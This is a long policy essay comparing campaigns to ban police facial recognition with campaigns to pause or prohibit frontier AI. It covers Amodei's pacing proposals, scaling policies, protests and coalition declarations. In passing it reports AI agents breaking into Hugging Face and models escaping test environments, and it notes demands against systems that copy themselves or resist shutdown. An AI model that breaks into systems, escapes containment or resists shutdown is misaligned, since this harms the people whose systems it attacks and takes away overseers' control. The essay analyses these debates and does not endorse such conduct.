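In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

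Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic committed only to the first step.

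According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too and said companies did not need to wait for an exemption from competition law before they began. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

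Pause advocates thought Amodei had drawn the wrong conclusion from his own warning. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but that the driver needed to stop.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October Anthropic had been giving six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have still not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Meanwhile, Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models.

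On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. The speed limit could include a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei is considering 60 to 90 days, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

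In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström called Anthropic's experiment with 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate and raised his figurative estimate of Amodei's proposed speed from 50 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumed for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed legal minimum. The actual delay may be shorter in both cases, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The longer legal period might come close to the extra year Amodei had hoped for in September, but Anthropic's experiment would not.

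The law could still lead to a halt, because Amodei would let the government block the release or even the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. His proposal resembles Manheim's idea of a regulator for frontier models but, like responsible scaling policies, would let developers continue until someone found a danger. His demand for binding law also does not fit well with Tegmark's description of Camp A as preferring voluntary commitments.

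Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he and the pause advocates disagree about whether to stop at all, or mainly about whether a global halt is achievable.

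Trump could veto any such bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed, and that it was possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

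## How far the two disputes resemble each other

Abolitionists who reject bias audits and pause advocates who reject responsible scaling policies make much the same complaint about reform. But the two groups want to stop different things, and different outcomes would satisfy them. The table compares the ethics camp's dispute over police technology with the safety camp's dispute over frontier AI.

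| | Facial recognition and predictive policing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What would stop** | Police use of software they already have | The building of models that do not exist yet |
| **Who suffers the harm** | People whom police watch, stop or arrest, often Black or poor | Potentially everyone, including future generations |
| **Evidence** | Error rates, arrest records, wrongful arrests | Tests of current models, escapes from test environments, expert forecasts |
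| **Whether a ban could be lifted** | Abolitionists want it to be permanent, while supporters of a moratorium name conditions | Most proposals name conditions, but Stop AI wants a permanent ban |
| **Role of the state** | The state uses the technology and would have to give it up | The state would have to stop companies and other states from building it |

### Present uses and future models

A city that bans facial recognition has a good idea of what it is giving up, because its police worked without the software until recently. It can also undo the ban. Prospect counts more than 20 American cities and states that banned or restricted police use of the technology, some of which later reversed the decision. Nobody knows what a country would lose by forgoing superintelligence. If pause advocates are right about the danger, a government that waited for proof of harm might be unable to correct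 its mistake. Pause advocates therefore argue mainly from what might happen, while abolitionists can point to what police have done.

The contrast isn't complete, because some calls for bans in the ethics camp also rest on risk. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, explains that civil society groups demand bans on uses of AI that breach human rights standards and on uses whose risks are "too high for a society to take", a phrase that a pause advocate could also use. But ARTICLE 19 adds that these uses very often disproportionately affect historically marginalised groups. An uncontrollable superintelligence, by contrast, would threaten everyone, including its developers.

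One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's 2023 post argued that a pause campaign is fundamentally different from earlier social movements because it does not ask people to right an injustice or stand up for a marginalised group, only to avoid killing everyone, themselves included. Another commenter, who worked in animal advocacy, replied that the size of the stakes does not determine the best strategy, and that an uncompromising demand suits a goal most people already share. Still, abolitionists have to convince people who are fairly safe from the police to care about those who are not, while pause advocates have to convince people that they are in danger themselves.

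Better measurements would probably help resolve the dispute over frontier AI more than the one over facial recognition. The two sides of the pause debate differ mostly in what they predict, so a reliable test of whether a model will stay under control could change many minds. People can agree on a face-matching program's error rate and still disagree about whether police should have it.

### The legitimation argument

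The two disputes are most alike in the claim that a test can protect the practice it is supposed to restrain. Brian Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, drew part of the comparison in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, using the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration. The administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from white mobs, but it described the threat as "lawless violence", which Murakawa argues made lawful police violence look legitimate. The aim of policy shifted from ending violence to modernising police bureaucracy. Many activists could then judge only how properly officials searched, arrested or executed each person.

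Chen feared that the demand for "safe AI", which the American and British governments had just taken up, would have a similar effect, and that activists would be left to audit and evaluate systems while companies went on extracting data and weakening workers. He thought that the well-funded safety camp increasingly set the terms of the debate. He did not mention that some members of that camp were making a similar complaint. Leahy and Alfour objected that the evaluation group ARC had made a moratorium look extreme by presenting its version of the scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

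Stark, Greene and Hoffmann (2020) had made the charge more broadly in *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems*. They reviewed ways of governing AI, including software for reducing bias, national strategies, industry standards and human rights frameworks. In their view, each had in practice supported the corporate and state power behind the technology. Standards, for example, help companies' products work together and so fit easily into the industry's plans for growth.

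These critics differ in their targets, but their argument can be stated in a common form:

1. The people who run a practice set the test for it, or decide what happens when they fail.
2. The test leaves out some of the harm that critics want to prevent.
3. Officials and the public take a passed test to mean that the whole practice is acceptable.
4. Without the test, they would have banned the practice or restricted it more tightly.

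*Conclusion:* The practice does more harm with the test than it would have done without it.

Nobody can be sure what would have happened without a test, so the claim about a lost ban is a claim about probability. Suppose a ban would remove all the harm, a test would remove 20 per cent of it, and a ban has a 30 per cent chance of passing without the test. Expected harm without the test is then 70 per cent of its present level. If the test lowers the chance of a ban to 10 per cent, expected harm is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and critics are right to oppose the test. If the chance falls only to 15 per cent, expected harm is 68 per cent, and they should accept it.

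More generally, let *r* be the share of the harm that the test removes, and let *q* and *s* be the chances of a ban without and with the test. The test makes things worse when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*.

If a ban has almost no chance, *q* is close to zero, and a test that removes a fair amount of harm can't do much damage. The argument is strongest when a ban is achievable and the test removes little harm.

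Bail reform in the United States came close to this. Green cites a 2018 survey in which 46 per cent of American voters supported ending cash bail and 24 per cent opposed it. Courts that adopted risk assessment instead may have given up a larger change that voters would have accepted. Green also warns that officials can take credit for an algorithmic reform while they ignore or block a more substantial one. The argument fails for the facial recognition audits that supporters of San Francisco's ban cited, because those audits made a ban more likely.

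Companies control their own capability thresholds. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report notes that many of the measures are voluntary and that the thresholds are often only implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test. The developer may still release a model that does badly on a particular benchmark if the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

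It is harder to show that the thresholds prevented a halt. Few governments were considering one in 2023, so there was little support for the thresholds to undermine. Leahy and Alfour blamed this lack of interest partly on the policies' supporters in the safety camp, but their evidence was what they had heard in their own meetings with politicians and investors. The argument has probably grown stronger since then, because more politicians now take a slowdown seriously and a reassuring threshold could lose pause advocates more support.

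Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had criticised for his silence, thought instead that responsible scaling policies would make regulation easier. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action was not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But he expected the policies to help regulators by showing what companies already did and by helping to legitimise the idea that "serious precautions can be necessary". A threshold can thus legitimise precautions as well as AI development.

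Events have given both sides some support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require safety frameworks, as Christiano might have hoped. It also warns that outsiders often cannot compare or audit the frameworks' thresholds, so a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming to keep commitments like those of its rivals. The paper proposes common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and automated AI research. These would address much of the complaint if someone other than the companies set them and had the power to enforce them.

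The two camps also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares today's practice with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse both AI companies and safety organisations of taking that decision over from society. They write mainly about military AI, where they want developers to meet established safety standards.

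Those standards could support a halt, depending on whose estimate of the danger one accepts. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year for every 10,000 people. Leahy and Alfour put the chance that everyone dies at more than 10 per cent if development continues. Spread over 20 years, 10 per cent is about 0.5 per cent a year, or 50 times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risks speculative and would not accept the estimate. Even so, a pause advocate could agree with them about who should decide and how strict the limit should be.

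### Whether a perfect fix would be enough

One way to tell an abolitionist from someone who wants a conditional halt is to ask whether each would still want the technology stopped if facial recognition never misidentified anyone, or if scientists had proved that a superintelligence would remain under human control. The abolitionist would, because they object to more than the technology's defects.

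Many opponents of facial recognition would object even to an accurate system, since it could follow everyone without error. Reason's *Debate* quotes European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, on another objection that greater accuracy would not resolve. People who need to enter a public space would have no choice but to let the system process their faces, which the network considers incompatible with informed consent.

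Green argues that more accurate predictions would not make predictive policing just. He points out that employers who illegally withhold wages take far more than all other thieves combined, but police rarely pursue them. A program that perfectly predicted every crime in the police's records would still send officers after poor people and leave those employers alone. Adding wage theft to the data would not resolve Green's objection, which is to the model of policing itself.

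Most pause advocates would give a different answer. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, when hundreds of people marched through London with PauseAI UK in November 2026, one of them told a reporter that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the larger systems until people could do it safely. Proof of safety would meet his condition, so he has more in common with Clare Garvie, who wanted a moratorium on police facial recognition until there were proper rules, than with people who never want police to have it.

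A conditional moratorium can also appeal to people who, like many signatories of the 2023 pause letter, want the technology to succeed. In January 2020 the European Commission was considering a five-year moratorium on facial recognition. According to VentureBeat's *Calls for facial recognition moratorium highlight need for protection from surveillance tech*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke in favour of it while stressing that AI has to be used in order to improve. The next month the Commission published a white paper that critics faulted for seeking to regulate facial recognition without banning it.

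Some pause advocates would want more than proof of control. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would keep the ban until there is both scientific consensus and strong public support, so even a perfectly controllable system could remain banned. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would give that owner enormous power, and campaigners who fear this object to it much as abolitionists object to accurate police software. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and would not accept even a perfect fix.

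Whether a fix would satisfy critics on the ethics side depends on what counts as a fix. Nabil Hassein objected to including Black people in facial recognition because of who would control it, and one group in Chicago willingly used data and classification to expose police misconduct. Such critics might accept similar software if someone else controlled it. But the institution would have to change first, and a vendor cannot bring that about with a software update.

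The distinction between a pause and a permanent ban may matter little until a company claims to have met the conditions for lifting a moratorium. Pause advocates will then ask to see the evidence, which supporters of a permanent ban will consider irrelevant.

### Less state power or more

Police abolitionists want to take money and authority from part of the state. Stark and colleagues present the Movement for Black Lives, which grew out of the Black Lives Matter protests, as an alternative to the usual AI ethics guidelines. The movement starts from the idea of a community without prisons and works back to the policies that would lead there. It wants communities to have democratic control over the technologies that authorities buy and use. A city council can do much of this by refusing to pay for surveillance, without creating a new agency.

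An enforced pause on frontier AI requires governments to do more. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reported that about 150 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026 to demand that the United States and China negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. One protester, a former software engineer, said that OpenAI would gain the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would if only the United States did. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would need to track chips, inspect data centres and punish violations.

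This conflict is real but not necessarily fatal. Abolitionists object above all to armed officers, prisons and the surveillance that supports them. Inspectors of a few large data centres exercise power over wealthy companies, much as labour inspectors do. A treaty would also bar the governments that signed it from building superintelligence for themselves. The conflict would get much worse if enforcement came to require watching people with ordinary computers.

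Stark and colleagues give abolitionists another reason for caution. They argue that officials who treat AI as a security threat tend to exaggerate dangers, adopt excessive countermeasures and leave decisions to a small group of experts. A pause run by security agencies could have all these faults even if the danger were real. Pause advocates can reduce the risk by asking for public inspection reports and legislative oversight, but they still need a strong enforcer if they expect some developers to cheat.

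Workers can stop some projects without giving the state more power. In 2018 the campaign Tech Won't Build It grew out of protests by Google employees against the company's military work, and it spread to Microsoft, Amazon and other firms. Participants claimed a say in how companies used AI because they built it, not because they were experts in ethics. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 instead asked the US government to act. Campaigners who urge safety-minded staff to quit are closer to Tech Won't Build It, but they face the problem the engineer in San Francisco described, that rivals may continue the work.

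### Gorz's distinction applied to four measures

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green returns to Gorz's idea of partial changes that open the way to larger ones and uses it to guide the choice of small reforms to algorithms. He offers principles instead of a fixed plan because what people can achieve depends on the politics of each setting. A measure has to be judged by what it does to the system around it and by who gains control.

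The same questions apply to the safety camp's measures if the system in question is the race to build ever more capable models. The table classifies four measures in the form their supporters usually propose.

| Measure | What it weakens | Who gains control | Type of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias audit** | A vendor's claim that its product works equally well for everyone | Auditors, and campaigners who can use the results | Usually reformist |
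| **Company capability threshold** | Little, as long as the company can change it | The company | Reformist |
| **Legal limit on training compute** | Developers' ability to build larger models | Government | Non-reformist if it is low enough and hard to raise |
| **Ban with conditions for lifting it** | A whole use or line of development, while the ban lasts | Whoever decides that the conditions are met | Depends on the conditions |

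A bias audit is reformist in that it usually leads to a better product, but auditors can also ask when nobody should use a product at all. Stark and colleagues describe a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that set out to define demographic categories for checking the diversity of face data. It also planned a rating system for contexts in which automated facial analysis should not be used. The ratings could help campaigners end particular uses, while the demographic categories would mainly help vendors improve their data. But affected communities had no obvious way to control either, and the institute's separate certification programme for AI was open only to corporate members of its standards association.

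A company capability threshold looks more promising if it leads to something stricter. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger called good scaling policies "basically necessary as a first step", and a first step towards binding limits could be a non-reformist reform. But Gorz also required such a reform to shift power, and a company that writes, applies and revises its own threshold keeps its power. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how easily a company can reverse such a step. A common threshold enforced by a regulator would be closer to a legal limit.

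A legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, such as the GPT-4 ceiling described in *Pause For Thought*, resembles Critical Resistance's preferred step of cutting the number of police officers. Both reduce the scale of an activity without waiting for a test to show that each instance is harmful. The limit would also require governments to build the monitoring systems that a broader halt would need. These features make it the safety camp's clearest candidate for a non-reformist reform. However, a limit set above anything companies planned to train would change nothing, and even a low one would become less effective as training methods improved.

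Politically, the compute limit fits Gorz's idea less well. He described structural reforms as creating "new centers of democratic decision making". A compute limit would give control to officials and technical inspectors, and the companies that already had the largest models could keep them. Like the police budget cut that Akbar imagined, it would also attract supporters who disagree about what should follow.

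Conditional bans with almost the same wording can be reformist or non-reformist, depending on what would lift them. If a ban on police facial recognition lasts only until error rates are equal across races, the vendor can end it by improving the software. If it lasts until the people whom police would scan agree to the technology's use, those people gain a power they did not have before. The call to prohibit superintelligence combines both kinds of condition, since developers could help produce a scientific consensus on safety but would still have to win over the public. The requirement for public support would shift power only if the law specified how to measure that support and barred the companies from judging it themselves.

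## Joint campaigns to stop or ban AI development

Campaigners who want many signatures often leave a ban's conditions vague, because people who oppose AI for different reasons would disagree about when to lift it. Akbar's imagined coalition to cut a police budget worked this way. Between October 2025 and March 2026, two public statements, a march in London and a bill in the US Congress brought together people who fear extinction and people who worry about jobs, children, electricity bills and corporate power. Some of the ethics camp's best-known members reject such alliances.

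### Agreeing on a demand but not on the reasons

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges who disagree about legal theory can still agree on how to decide a case. He called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Outside the courts, people can agree to protect an endangered species without first convincing each other of their reasons. Some may think humans have duties to nature, while others think the species keeps an ecosystem stable or might one day yield a medicine.

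Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They proposed that people concerned with near-term problems and people concerned with long-term ones cooperate on selected policies that both groups value, while keeping their own views. The camps could cooperate this way without first agreeing on how likely people are to lose control of AI, a question they have failed to settle since 2023.

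An agreement of this kind is easiest to keep while the only options are a halt and no halt. Suppose a woman opposes a new data centre because it would raise her electricity bill, and her neighbour opposes it because a company would use it to train a dangerous model. If the company then offers a third option, to build the centre but pay for all the extra power, the woman may accept, but the offer does nothing about her neighbour's concern.

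Turning a demand to stop or ban AI development into law requires choices that may divide a coalition. The law must define its terms, and a definition that satisfies one ally may leave out what another cares about. When opponents offer part of what the coalition wants, its members must decide which part they would give up. A vague demand postpones these decisions, which is why it attracts so many people and why its support is hard to interpret.

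### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is one sentence with two conditions for lifting the ban. It came out on 22 October, and Nolan reported on it the same day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute said the call had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, later counted more than 50,000.

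The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes signatories with very different worries. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, mentions human rights, inequality and the planet. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". The safety camp is well represented, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among others, but none of the people named in the announcement is known mainly for work on algorithmic discrimination or police surveillance. Some people from the ethics camp may well be among the tens of thousands who signed. Still, the organisers united Republicans and Democrats more than they united the two camps.

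The signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The announcement and the statement also define superintelligence differently. The announcement describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, requires it to do so significantly and at "essentially all" of them. A model that was better than everyone at research and hacking but poor at some other kinds of thinking might meet the first definition but not the second.

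Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Scott Alexander and others replied, much as Tegmark did, that the details could come later. Both claims can be true, since the signatures show that many people want superintelligence stopped in some way, but not that they would support any particular law.

Even specialists who agree on a ban find the wording difficult. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a separate statement for people who had worked on AI alignment and related research. Some refused to sign even though they thought a ban was desirable. The organisers liked the phrase "some form of global ban or pause" because it left open how long it would last.

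No ban followed, and the Future of Life Institute repeated the demand almost word for word in the longer declaration it coordinated the next spring.

### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that attendance peaked at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen.

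The organisers wanted different things. PauseAI calls for a pause in training the most powerful models. Pull the Plug, founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should be developed. At the march the two groups could agree on a general demand to slow down. But Pull the Plug's demand would be met even if an assembly voted to let training continue, an outcome PauseAI opposes.

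PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Illustrators in the crowd said that AI companies were taking their work and replacing them, and many marchers worried about data centres' water use. No speech about facial recognition or racial bias appears in Transformer's long account. So the march brought the safety camp together with artists, environmentalists and critics of big technology companies more than with researchers from the ethics camp.

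Phil Hazelden, a programmer in the safety camp who fears human extinction from AI, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and disliked what he saw as generic left-wing hostility to technology companies. He supported alliances between groups that disagree deeply, but did not feel the other side was cooperating with him, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

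Three weeks later, about 200 people in San Francisco joined a march with a narrower demand. The march, called Stop the AI Race, asked the heads of the big AI companies to commit to a pause if all the others did the same. Its main organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had looked for a request that people working at AI companies could support, rather than trying to hold the largest possible protest. The writer Robin Sloan joined another of these marches in July because he admired the precision of the demand. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would have stayed away from a march with the diffuse message "AI BAD".

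A precise demand can therefore attract people whom a broad one repels, but it gives an illustrator or an opponent of data centres less reason to come. Trazzi also left the practical details of a pause unsettled, which in Understanding AI's view helped him gather more people. When a journalist asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in January whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, he answered "I think so". An executive risks little by saying that while his rivals show no sign of stopping.

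### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration includes

The third campaign was more ambitious. Religious groups, unions, conservatives, progressive organisations and AI researchers drafted a declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration, published on 4 March 2026, contains 33 principles, although the newspaper Dawn counted 34. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree with the "spirit" of these principles, so signing does not commit anyone to every principle.

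The signatories come from both camps. Those from the safety camp include PauseAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about the risk of extinction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also signed, as did the consumer group Public Citizen and Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance.

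On 19 April, the signatories listed for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) did not include the ethics camp's main research organisations, such as the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, nor did they include Timnit Gebru or Emily Bender. Some of them may have signed later, since the list has grown and had 908 individuals and 313 organisations in November. These totals are weaker evidence of support than they seem, because the April list included very small businesses and named several organisations twice.

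The table compares the declaration's principles with some of the concerns that each camp has raised.

| Concern | What the declaration demands |
|---|---|
| **Loss of human control** | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, off-switches for powerful systems, and no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| **Corporate power** | No AI monopolies, bailouts or undue influence over regulators |
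| **Harm to the public** | Legal liability for developers and users of AI, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| **Personal data** | Rights to see, correct and delete it, including from training data |
| **Racial bias** | Nothing specific |
| **Facial recognition and predictive policing** | Nothing specific |

The declaration includes a general principle that AI must not curtail individual liberty or freedom of association. Opponents of live facial recognition could cite it, but police forces could endorse it and still argue that their cameras comply. Although the declaration doesn't mention extinction, it includes the safety camp's demand to prohibit superintelligence but omits the ethics camp's demands to end particular police technologies. One plausible reason is that some conservative signatories would have rejected limits on the police, though others distrust government surveillance.

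The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, added a supplement in which it supported the declaration's spirit but also called for stronger collective bargaining, protection for workers' civil rights and AI that does not lead to "discriminatory" outcomes. This is the only mention of discrimination on the page. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that the liability provisions would need more detail before they could become policy. Both organisations could sign because the declaration left these matters for later.

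Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, is one of the most surprising names on the November list. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he said in the spring that he was focused on achieving "superintelligence", which he described in terms of whether models can deliver "product value" to businesses. Under that definition, he could pursue superintelligence and sign a declaration against it without contradicting himself. A law would need a single definition, and he or some of his fellow signatories would object to it.

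The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters preferred the declaration's general approach, while 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The first option combined human control with child protection, privacy, liability and limits on concentrated power, so both a parent worried only about chatbots and someone worried only about extinction would have chosen it. On superintelligence alone, 69 per cent agreed with a prohibition and 9 per cent disagreed. The poll did not measure which principles people would give up to win the others.

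The institute also launched an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign brought the declaration's themes to a wider audience, but the coalition has not yet had to decide in a negotiation which themes take priority.

### The bill to halt data centres

Three weeks after the declaration appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would stop companies from building data centres until Congress passed legislation that made AI "safe and effective", shared its economic gains and prevented it from raising electricity and utility prices. The bill would also impose wide export controls to keep AI development from moving abroad.

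A halt to construction appeals to the safety camp because it would slow the growth of computing power, and to environmental and labour groups because it would give them leverage over the industry. But the bill did not define "safe" or "effective", or set out how to reach an international treaty. Transformer called it a "messaging bill" with virtually no chance of becoming law.

Its sponsors had different priorities. Sanders spoke at length about AI's threat to human survival. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, took this as a sign that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the movement. He cited Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to prevail when the allies have to make trade-offs, because they have more members and bigger lobbies.

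Local campaigns against data centres show how such trade-offs could arise. In September 2025 hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, about a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke against it, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with farms or factories, and that some safety advocates say so too. An advocate who corrects her allies on this may weaken the campaign, but if she keeps quiet she appears to endorse a claim she believes is false. Residents may also stop campaigning once they have blocked the data centre in their own town, although a company could build it elsewhere and train the same model there.

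Elections have already divided these allies. In a North Carolina primary that March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In California, Scott Wiener, who wrote several AI safety bills, was running for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety organisations of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Leahy and Alfour, who belong to the safety camp, made a similar complaint in 2023.

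One reader of Transformer's article thought the coalition could still work if safety advocates earned the populist left's trust by supporting some of its other demands. The reader said Sanders could connect the groups because nobody suspects him of promoting big technology companies. But his next event alienated some critics in the ethics camp.

### Why critics in the ethics camp refuse

In late April, Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark, the pause campaigner David Krueger and two Chinese researchers. Tegmark welcomed what he called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". A few days later, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, discussed the panel on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) were appalled that a politician they otherwise respected had accepted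 the safety camp's account of the danger.

Maréchal said that people in progressive non-profits had urged her to ally with the safety camp, because the same policies would reduce both discrimination and existential risk. She told them this was "not possible, because the X-risk thing is made up". Her conclusion doesn't follow, because even if superintelligence is impossible, a law that makes developers liable for harm still helps people whom an AI system has wronged, whatever its other supporters believe. Her worry about honesty is more serious, since campaigners might be tempted to invent a link between a civil rights law and a catastrophe they consider imaginary. But an agreement like the one Stix and Maas proposed doesn't require this, because each side can openly give its own reasons.

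Like DAIR in 2023, the three also objected that the panel shifted responsibility from companies to software. Maréchal noted that people who discuss nuclear weapons never imagine that the bombs make decisions. Bender added that nuclear treaties limit what governments themselves do, whereas an AI treaty would require them to regulate companies. This difference does not necessarily rule out an AI treaty, since the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals also led governments to restrict what private companies made.

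The declaration partly addresses their concerns about responsibility. Its principles on liability would hold developers and executives responsible for harm, and another principle would require companies to describe their products' abilities honestly. Hanna thought that Tegmark cared about an imaginary scenario and not about concentrated corporate power, but Tegmark helped coordinate a declaration that opposes AI monopolies. It is unclear how hard he and the Future of Life Institute would fight for that principle if they could win the prohibition without it.

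Hanna also repeated the distraction argument, saying that the debate over California's vetoed AI safety bill had crowded out proposals on discrimination and workers' rights. Maréchal thought that money made an alliance look more attractive than it was, because effective altruists fund candidates, fellowships and think tanks. The Future of Life Institute does have a lot of influence over these campaigns. It organised both public statements and is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Fortune (2026). The declaration does not mention police technology, an omission that would fit equally well with the wealthiest partner having set the priorities or with a compromise between left and right.

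Bender argues that warnings about dangerous AI also advertise it. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC in May that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In her view, companies use them to divert attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. If she is right, signing a statement against superintelligence would help the companies by confirming that they might soon build it. Bender spoke to the BBC two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since that attack, it has been harder to describe the loss of control over AI agents as purely imaginary, although the attack does not show that superintelligence is possible.

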